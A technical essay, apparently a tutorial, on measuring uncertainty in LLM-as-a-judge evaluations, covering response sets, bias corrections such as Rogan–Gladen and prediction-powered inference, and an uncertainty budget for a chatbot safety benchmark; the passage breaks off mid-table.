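Suppose ten raters must choose one label for the sarcastic reply, and they split five to five. Maybe half of them think it is clearly toxic and the other half think it clearly isn't. Or maybe all ten would accept both labels, and five happened to pick each. The forced labels look the same in both cases, because

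share choosing "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting both

where f is how often raters who accept both labels pick "yes". Forced labels reveal only the left side, and many combinations on the right produce the same number. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has a label of its own. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, achieves this.

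With response sets, raters select every label they would accept, and the reference for an item is the share of raters who accept each label. For example, 70% might accept "toxic" and 60% might accept "not toxic". This matters for choosing a judge because people and judges can differ in how they pick one label when they would accept both. If people tend to label such replies "not toxic" and a judge tends to label them "toxic", a forced choice counts the difference as errors by the judge.

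In this invented example, a panel reads 100 replies and agrees that 30 are toxic, 40 are not, and 30 could go either way. If it has only two labels, the panel marks the last 30 "not toxic". Judge A identifies most of the borderline replies as borderline, but labels them toxic if it must choose. Judge B rarely identifies them as borderline and labels nearly all of them not toxic. The table shows how often each judge agrees with the panel.

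| | Toxic (30) | Not toxic (40) | Either (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, two labels | 29 | 39 | 3 | 71 |
| Judge B, two labels | 24 | 38 | 28 | 90 |
| Judge A, "either" allowed | 29 | 39 | 26 | 94 |
| Judge B, "either" allowed | 24 | 38 | 5 | 67 |

B does much better than A with two labels and much worse with three. Which one an operator should prefer depends on the job. A platform that wants to block everything that could reasonably count as toxic would need to block 60 of these replies. Using the two-label verdicts, A would block 57 and B only 28. A platform that wants to block only clearly toxic replies would need to block 30, and B's two-label verdicts come much closer to that number.

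Comparing the full split of forced labels, instead of the majority label, can still favor the wrong judge. In a worked example by Guerdan and colleagues, people choose the first of two labels 40% of the time. One judge looks perfect because it also chooses the first label 40% of the time, but it never considers that label the only acceptable one. Another judge finds the same labels acceptable as people do, but it looks worse because it picks the first label when both are acceptable, while people pick the second.

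### How much the choice of judge can change

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging the toxicity of online comments, the fluency of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. A preprint of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives the details for eight models. Each model rated every item ten times with a forced choice and ten times with a response set. From these ratings, the researchers estimated how often a model that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

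The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, between 3 and 100 per item. Guerdan and colleagues therefore simulated the human response sets, trying a range of values for how often people who chose the negative label would have accepted the positive one. They then picked the best judge by each widely used measure of agreement and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is.

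Guerdan and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the judge chosen with forced labels performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. On summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. On one of the sentence tasks, the judge that scored best on a standard measure also performed best at the task itself.

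These results show how bad the problem can get, but not how often it occurs. The human response sets are simulated, and for the toxicity task the researchers deliberately sampled comments that people disagreed about. Both jobs also use response sets to define success, so an output counts as toxic if enough raters would accept that label. An operator who wants to block only what people actually choose to call toxic has less reason to switch.

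Guerdan and colleagues recommend that operators who do switch to response sets compare, for each label, the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, and average the squared differences. If forced labels already exist, one or two hundred extra ratings in both formats are enough to estimate how one translates into the other. In a simulation, this shortcut worked almost as well as having all the response sets, but the simulation applied the same translation to every item in a task, as the shortcut assumes. That assumption may not hold for real raters, who are probably more willing to accept a second label for a sarcastic insult than for a weather report.

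Response sets also become unwieldy on longer scales. A five-point scale allows 31 different sets, so the researchers reduced the summary ratings to two categories.

### Definitional uncertainty

In the invented example, 30% of the replies are toxic if only the clear cases count, and 60% if every defensible case does. Neither more raters nor a better judge would narrow this range. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty, which JCGM defines as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. In practice, no measurement of that quantity can have a smaller uncertainty. Under *true quantity value*, JCGM adds that an incomplete definition leaves a set of true values rather than one, as with the steel bar at an unstated temperature.

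Reporting both ends of the range from 30% to 60% is more useful than converting it to a standard uncertainty, because readers can understand what each end means. Dividing the half-width by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 8.7 points, but reporting that figure would suggest that the range contains a single true rate that is still unknown.

An operator can often do better by improving the definition. JCGM notes that changing the detail in a definition changes its definitional uncertainty, and Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to specify the task fully. If the rubric states that insults count as toxic even when the user asked for them, the sarcastic reply has one correct label. Clear instructions also save money. In a simulation with 50 artificial judges, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three on an underspecified one.

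A tighter rubric is probably enough for many tasks, such as checking a drug dose against a formulary. It works less well for qualities like helpfulness, and it can raise agreement simply because everyone follows the same arbitrary rule. The toxicity task already asked how likely a comment was to make the reader leave a discussion, and people still disagreed. Some of that disagreement depends on who is reading, so the definition must also state whose judgment counts, such as users in one country or licensed radiologists. A "maybe" label records the ambiguity without removing it.

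### Rankings without reference labels

Even if the rubric is clear and every answer has one true score, an operator may have no reference labels. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied when judges' scores alone are enough to rank several models. They assumed unlimited data, so the only remaining problem was not knowing what errors the judges make.

With two possible scores, such as correct and incorrect, an operator can recover the models' true ranking under fairly mild conditions. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and its Youden's J is positive, a model with a higher pass rate is truly better, though the operator still doesn't know how good either model is. If judges may treat their own answers differently, the operator can still recover the ranking from at least two judges and four models, as long as each judge treats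 all the other models alike.

With three or more possible scores, this can fail. In another invented example, a judge gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a correct one. The first two rows below show the scores it reports per 100 answers. The last two show the true scores if the judge marks a third of all partly correct answers as wrong but makes no other errors.

| | Wrong (0) | Partly correct (1) | Correct (2) | Average score |
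|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, reported | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Model B, reported | 38 | 20 | 42 | 1.04 |
| Model A, if the judge is too harsh | 10 | 60 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Model B, if the judge is too harsh | 28 | 30 | 42 | 1.14 |

Model B is better if the judge is perfect, but model A is better if the judge is too harsh. Both explanations fit the reported scores exactly, so no number of additional answers would show which model is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges, even when each judge treats all models alike and is less likely to give better answers the lowest score.

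The proof uses each judge's distribution of scores separately. If several judges made independent errors, their pattern of agreement could provide more information, but judges trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. Many rankings are also safe in practice, because no plausible set of judge errors reverses the order of two models whose scores are far enough apart.

Vossler and colleagues handle the close cases with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the errors a judge might make, and give more weight to the possibilities that explain the reported scores well. Each possibility implies a ranking, so the result is a range of ranks for every model. The range reflects both the limited number of questions and the uncertainty about the judge. When the data are not enough to determine the order, the answer depends on the prior, so they repeat the analysis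 with other priors, varying how unevenly a judge may treat different models and how good the judges are likely to be.

They compared this method with the bootstrap, which resamples the data and treats the judges' scores as correct. On GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, two fairly weak judges scored 19 models. The other two benchmarks came with existing scores. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained a model's true rank, and how well the estimated ranking correlated with the true one. The Bayesian results exclude judges' scores for their own model family and allow some uneven treatment.

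| Benchmark | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian | Correlation, bootstrap | Correlation, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 72% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| TLDR (summaries) | 73% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.75 |

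The intervals improved much more consistently than the rankings did. On Omni-MATH, allowing for very uneven treatment raised coverage to 90%, although the "true" ranks there come from a language model that could see reference solutions. An operator without labels could not have known to choose this setting, but could have seen that the Omni-MATH ranking changed with the setting while the others barely changed. Operators who publish a ranking should therefore state which positions hold under all the priors they consider plausible.

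### Unsure judges and unsettled questions

If a judge gives a sarcastic reply a 50% chance of being toxic, a reader can't tell whether the judge is unsure or the question has no settled answer. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that judges' scores for the same item vary between runs and are almost arbitrary in the worst case. This variation comes from the judge, and it can occur even on questions that any expert would answer without hesitation.

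Collecting a judge's response set several times for the same item helps to distinguish an unsettled question from an uncertain judge. If the judge accepts both labels in nearly every run, it is consistently reporting that the question is unsettled, but if it accepts only "toxic" in half the runs and only "not toxic" in the other half, the judge is uncertain. Both patterns reflect only the judge's own assessment, so the operator also needs response sets from people for some items, to check whether the judge accepts both labels where people do.

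If the judge is unsure, a stronger judge or an expert may settle the matter. If either verdict is defensible under the rubric, another expert only adds another opinion, and the item should go to whoever is responsible for the rubric. A report on 1,000 replies could therefore list 280 as toxic, 400 as not toxic, 290 as defensible either way under the current rubric, and 30 as awaiting a verdict because the judge was unsure.

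## Correcting a benchmark score for the judge's errors

A benchmark score from a judge is usually the share of a model's answers that the judge passes. Because the judge makes mistakes, this share differs from the share experts would pass, and grading more answers does not remove the difference. Vossler and colleagues had no reference labels, so they had to consider every error a judge might plausibly make. An operator with a few hundred labels can instead estimate the judge's errors and correct the score for them, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

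### From the raw pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge passes 600 of a model's 1,000 answers. The usual report would be a score of 0.60, perhaps with a 95% interval of ±0.03 from the standard formula for a proportion. The operator has also run the judge on 200 answers with reference labels, 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge passed 90 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity (Se) is 0.9, its specificity (Sp) is 0.7, and its Youden's J is 0.6.

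The measurand is θ, the share of the model's answers that are truly correct. The judge passes some correct answers and, by mistake, some incorrect ones, so the expected raw pass rate is

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

For this judge, the raw rate p is 0.30 if every answer is wrong and 0.90 if every answer is right. It equals the true rate θ only when θ = 0.75. The raw rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so raw scores make weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

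Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p − (1 − Sp)) / J

The numerator subtracts the pass rate the judge would give if every answer were wrong, and dividing by J undoes the compression. Here θ = (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50, so the raw score was ten points too high, more than three times its stated margin of error.

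The corrected score depends on three estimates, and the law of propagation of uncertainty combines their errors. A small change in p changes θ by 1/J times as much. For the specificity the factor is (1 − θ)/J, and for the sensitivity it is −θ/J. With n graded answers, m₀ labelled incorrect answers and m₁ labelled correct ones, the squared standard uncertainty is

u(θ)² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

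The first term is the luck of which answers were in the benchmark. The other two come from the limited number of labels. For the example, the formula gives this small budget:

| Source | Standard uncertainty of the estimate | Contribution to θ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, from 1,000 answers | 0.015 | 0.026 | 24% |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect answers | 0.046 | 0.038 | 53% |
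| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 23% |
| Combined | | 0.052 | |

The plain normal interval is therefore 0.50 ± 0.10. Because that formula is unreliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.60.

### Why more answers cannot replace labels

Grading more answers narrows the interval only slightly. The margin falls from 0.10 to 0.09 with 10,000 answers and is still 0.09 with a million, because only the first term of the formula shrinks. The uncorrected report in a sense gets worse, because after a million answers it would read 0.60 ± 0.001 with the true value still near 0.50. On their conference poster, Lee and colleagues note the need for labels.

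If people must label 200 answers anyway, the operator could also estimate θ without the judge. When those answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the share labelled correct estimates θ with a margin of ±0.07. This margin is narrower than the corrected score's, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score has a smaller variance than plain human labelling with the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above 0.71, which means the judge must be right on more than 85% of the correct answers and more than 85% of the incorrect ones. Even if the judge is right on 90% of each, the corrected score has the larger variance when fewer than 17% or more than 83% of the answers are correct.

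None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, since each is a single user's vote and a second user would not always agree. On AlpacaEval, another set of preference judgments, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

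### How to divide the labels

In the example, uncertainty about the specificity matters most, so additional labels should go mainly to incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for judges that make few errors:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

The square root increases the share of labels for the kind of answer the judge misjudges more often, and the first factor increases the share for the more common kind. The error rates are not known in advance, so the operator first labels a pilot set, for instance ten answers of each kind, and uses it to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

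In the example, the rule assigns about 107 labels to incorrect answers and 93 to correct ones, which hardly changes the interval. The rule helps more when one kind of answer is much more common. If 90% of the answers were correct, the same judge would have a raw pass rate of 0.84, and the rule would assign 150 labels to correct answers and 50 to incorrect ones. The margin would be 0.084, compared with 0.097 for an even split of the labels.

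Nobody knows which answers are correct until someone has labelled them, which makes it hard to collect incorrect answers for measuring the judge's specificity. Collecting them only from answers the judge failed would leave out the incorrect answers it passed, so the specificity estimate would be too high. Deliberately writing wrong answers avoids this problem, but the invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. It is safer to use old benchmark answers that people have already labelled, provided that the judge makes the same errors on them.

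### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge from the example with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0 to 1 and repeated each case 10,000 times. At all but a few of these values, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

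In the simulation, the judge's errors followed the assumed model by design, so the test on Chatbot Arena data was more realistic. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers of six older models against random opponents, and the goal was to estimate each model's win rate according to users. The researchers used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's errors and tested the correction on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

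Such wide intervals can make a ranking worse. The table shows how often the scores ranked all six models in the same order as the users' votes did.

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The raw scores GPT-4.1 gave were already in nearly the right order. Two pairs of neighbouring models had true win rates only about six points apart, so noise in the correction could easily swap them. The correction helped when there were more labels. It could change the order only because the judge's error rates differed from model to model. If an operator applies one sensitivity and one specificity to every model, the correction stretches the scores but doesn't change their order.

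The same approach works for scales with more than two marks, but the correction is harder to estimate precisely. Sensitivity and specificity are replaced by a table showing how often the judge gives each possible mark to answers that deserve a particular mark, and the operator inverts this table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point review scale and a judge that avoided extreme marks. The judge gave a "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 deserved one. Correcting with 200 labels lowered the count to 265 but made its standard error five times as large. A six-point scale has 30 error rates to estimate, compared with two for a pass-or-fail judge, and some marks may be too rare to supply enough labelled examples.

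### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to learn about the judge. If the labelled answers come from the model under test, they also show directly how good the model is, and that information goes to waste. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps it. The operator measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the raw score:

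θ = p − (p_cal − y_cal)

Here y_cal is the share of the labelled answers that are correct, and p_cal is the share of them that the judge passes. Of the 200 labelled answers in the example, 100 are correct and the judge passes 120, so its average error is +0.10 and the estimate is again 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

θ = y_cal + λ(p − p_cal)

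Setting λ = 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The operator picks the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example, that λ is 0.52.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, optimally tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.35 to 0.44 wide for PPI. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative, with widths of 0.76 to 0.96.

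The judges contributed very little in that test because their J was only between 0.14 and 0.46. Each comparison had 41 to 49 labels, and the standard formula for a proportion gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those labels alone. Even in the example with J = 0.6, PPI++ with 1,000 verdicts is only as precise as 291 human labels would be, so the operator needs about 90 fewer labels.

Lee and colleagues accept that their estimator has a higher variance. They defend it by arguing that labels often come from an earlier data set with a different share of correct answers. Suppose the operator in the example now tests a stronger model, 80% of whose answers are correct, and reuses the old labels. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so it passes 78% of the new answers. The last column of the table shows what each method would report.

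| Method | 95% margin for the first model | Estimate for the stronger model (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | ±0.07 | 0.50 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.10 | 0.80 |
| PPI | ±0.07 | 0.68 |
| PPI++ | ±0.06 | 0.59 |

PPI fails because the judge's average error depends on how many answers are correct. That error was +0.10 for the first model and is −0.02 for the second. PPI++ does even worse here because it gives the old labels more weight. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where half of the test answers were correct and the share of correct answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased.

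Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing versions of PPI lack a general way to handle new items whose observable features differ from those of the labelled items, and develops versions that have one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a third approach, constrained maximum likelihood. It notes that users of Rogan–Gladen typically estimate the judge's error rates first and then adjust a finished score.

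*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives which λ would let PPI++ give the right answer with another model's labels. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, their raw pass rates differ by J times the true difference. Only λ = 1/J recovers the true difference, and it turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the numbers in the table, this gives 0.50 + (0.78 − 0.60)/0.6 = 0.80. PPI++ is more efficient because it uses labels for the model under test. Without those labels, any method has to divide by J and assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's answers.

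### When error rates from one model are used for another

Fiedler tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so every true accuracy is known. The test compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each answer's reasoning without its final letter and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option.

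Fiedler used one third of the questions for labels and the rest for testing. Qwen represented an established model with labeled answers, and Gemma 3 represented a new model with none. Fiedler therefore estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. For comparison, other versions used labels from both models. The table gives the judges' J on each model's answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

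| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |

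In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. In mathematics, it was ahead by only 0.3 points. These are the estimated differences in points, with positive numbers favouring Gemma 3:

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
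| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, same total number of labels as in the shared version | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
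| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction makes Gemma 3 look 33 points worse at biology, with the whole interval below −19. The raw difference of −12.7 already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction could not fix it. When two models share one set of error rates, the specificity term cancels, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Qwen's J is 0.38, so −12.7 becomes about −33.

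The error arose because the judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also passed 60.5% of Qwen's incorrect answers. If Qwen's rates applied to Gemma 3, its raw pass rate would be 60.5% even if all its answers were wrong. Its actual raw rate was 69.9%, so the formula estimates its accuracy as (69.9 − 60.5)/(98.8 − 60.5), or about 25%, when its true accuracy was 77%.

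In general, if ΔSe and ΔSp are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, the bias in its corrected score is

bias = (θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp) / J

where θ is the new model's true accuracy and J comes from the borrowed labels. The numerator is the amount by which the judge's actual pass rate for the new model differs from the rate that the borrowed errors predict. The correction treats this mismatch as a difference in quality and magnifies it by 1/J. For Gemma 3 in biology, the mismatch was −17 points, and dividing by 0.38 gives a bias of −46 points. That accounts for most of the 52-point error in the reported score.

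Both judges passed exactly 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests the cause lay in the answers. Gemma 3 may often have chosen the right letter with reasoning that did not support it. The judges were told to fail such answers, but the answer key counts them as correct. If Gemma 3 did answer this way, some of the judges' "errors" occurred because the judges and the answer key measured different things. The correction can handle this mismatch only if it is equally common in both models' answers.

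PPI++ got the sign right in biology, but its estimates were about nine or ten points too high, and three of the four intervals miss the true difference. Fiedler takes this to mean that no method is reliable with such a poor judge, but an unlucky choice of labelled questions seems at least as likely an explanation. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, which are unbiased on average. All four estimates also come from the same random division of the questions, so one unlucky division would affect them all.

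### Checking whether error rates carry over

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them. A low J is a sign that any correction will be unstable, and a clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models. In biology, J was clearly low and clearly differed between the models. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

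A small difference in J, however, is only weak evidence that a shared correction is reliable. For both judges in mathematics, the interval for this difference included zero, yet the shared correction indicated with confidence that Qwen was the better of two nearly equal models. In engineering, another of Fiedler's subjects, the difference for Mistral Large was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.04, and the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

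The engineering case shows that comparing J alone can understate the effect of a judge's leniency towards one model. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and the interval for that difference clearly excluded zero. Its sensitivity was about 5 points higher for Gemma 3. These differences partly cancel in J but add up in the bias formula, because a judge that is more lenient towards one model passes more of that model's correct and incorrect answers. Operators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as comparing J.

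Even then, a check on a small sample can miss a difference in the judge's error rates that is large enough to distort the comparison. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and two models each answer three quarters of the questions correctly. An operator would need roughly 10,000 labelled answers from each model to show that using the same error rates for both shifts the comparison by no more than two points. With that many labels, the operator would have no reason to share error rates, since the human labels alone would settle most comparisons.

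If the judge's errors depend on something observable, such as the length of an answer, a partial remedy takes less work. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results according to each group's share of the test. This works if length is the reason the judge treats two models differently. It would not have helped with correct answers whose reasoning fails to support them, unless someone had thought to group the answers by whether their reasoning held up.

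### What the report should contain

For the example at the start of this section, a report might read:

> The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a pass rate of 0.50 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.60), from a raw rate of 0.60 on 1,000 answers. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.60, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. These estimates come from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers by the tested model, as labelled by experts. The interval covers the sampling of answers and labels, but not changes in the prompt or the choice of judge.

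Fiedler's checklist covers most of what a report of a corrected score should include: the quantity being estimated, the correction used, the source and number of the labels, the judge's error rates with intervals, and the kinds of randomness the stated interval accounts for. The report should also give the raw rate, so that a reader with better estimates of the judge's errors can redo the correction. If the score has to meet a fixed threshold, the report should also include a decision rule.

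The 200 labels here are for the model's own answers, so PPI++ would be the better choice and would narrow the interval to about 0.44 to 0.56. Rogan–Gladen is for when the labeled answers come from elsewhere, and a report that uses it should give evidence that the judge makes the same errors on the answers being scored.

A report comparing two models should give the judge's error rates for both, the differences between them, and whether the models shared labels. If both models answered the same questions, the report should compare them question by question so that the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out.

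Reports should give each model's score alongside the difference between them, because the difference can be correct even when both scores are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. Its raw scores still put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6.

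## An uncertainty budget for a safety benchmark

Even a corrected benchmark score depends on the operator's choice of judge and wording of the grading prompt. An interval that covers only the sampling of answers and labels omits the uncertainty from these two choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured their effects on a safety benchmark and combined them with the usual sampling error into a "total evaluation error".

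The benchmark, AILuminate, tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. The non-profit MLCommons publishes it and also paid Messing's salary for the work. AILuminate's technical paper explains how to bound a score using the judges' rates of false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts, but the public leaderboard shows only a grade from Poor to Excellent.

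### 50,760 verdicts on 141 answers

Messing took 36 of the benchmark's public prompts and collected answers from one model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.1), xAI (Grok 4.1 Fast), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) and DeepSeek (Chat v3.1). After dropping three refusals, he had 141 answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked every answer safe or unsafe. He ran each judge with five wordings of the grading prompt and three temperatures (which control how random a model's output is), and repeated every combination eight times. That makes 141 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 verdicts, about 94% of them "safe".

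The variance model codes each verdict as 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe and splits it into a sum:

verdict = overall average + item + prompt + temperature + judge + item×prompt + item×temperature + prompt×temperature + item×judge + prompt×judge + remainder + repeat noise

An item is a question and one answer to it, and "prompt" means the wording of the grading instructions. The judge term is a judge's overall leniency. If GPT-4o passes two more answers per hundred than the average judge, its judge term is +0.02. The item×judge term is a judge's extra leniency or strictness on one item, for example when GPT-4o is the only judge to fail a weak refusal.

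Fitting the model gives each term a variance, called a variance component. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, covers its use for AI.

### The budget

A benchmark reports an average, and averaging shrinks some components much more than others. With N items, M judges, V prompt wordings and R repeats, and leaving out temperature, which hardly mattered here, the squared standard uncertainty of the average is

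u² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item×judge)/(NM) + σ²(item×prompt)/(NV) + σ²(prompt×judge)/(VM) + σ²(repeats)/(NVMR)

The formula divides each component by the number of separate values of it that go into the average. With three judges, it divides the leniency component by three, no matter how many answers they mark.

| Source | Share of the variance of one verdict | Values averaged | Share of the variance of the average | Standard uncertainty, in percentage points |
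|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall leniency | about 1% | 3 | 43.8% | 1.2 |
| Differences between items in a hazard category | 18% | 141 | 20.8% | 0.9 |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 44% | 423 | 16.7% | 0.8 |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% | 0.7 |
| Prompt wording alone | under 1% | 5 | under 0.5% | under 0.2 |
| Repeat noise | 28% | 50,760 | under 0.5% | under 0.1 |
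| Everything else | 8% | | about 6% | 0.5 |
| Combined | 100% | | 100% | 1.9 |

Messing reports most of the shares. The two "about 1%" entries and the last column are calculated from those shares and from his standard error of 1.4 points, which leaves out the judges' overall leniency.

Disagreement about particular items is the largest source of variance in a single verdict, but much of it averages out over 423 combinations of judge and item. Overall leniency adds very little variance to a single verdict but is the largest source of variance in the average. Repeat noise makes up over a quarter of the variance of a single verdict and almost none of the variance of the average.

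A new prompt wording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These changes partly cancel across a panel, so the average effect is close to zero, but an operator who uses a single judge is exposed to the full shift in that judge's verdicts.

Whether the judges' leniency belongs in the budget depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the benchmark defines "safe" as the average verdict of these three judges, their leniency is part of the definition, and the standard uncertainty is 1.4 points. If the score should hold for other reasonable judges, leniency adds uncertainty, and the total is 1.9 points. The choice also changes what to improve first. For the fixed panel, doubling the number of items cuts the variance by 39%. If the score should hold for other judges, doubling the items cuts the variance by about 22%, while doubling the number of judges cuts it by about 37%.

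### What a design study predicts

Once the components are known, the same formula predicts the uncertainty of designs that nobody has run, which is called a design study. The table starts with one judge, one prompt and one run on 141 items, then triples these numbers one at a time. The standard uncertainties are calculated from the components above, with judges in general as the target.

| Design | Verdicts | Standard uncertainty, in points |
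|---|---|---|
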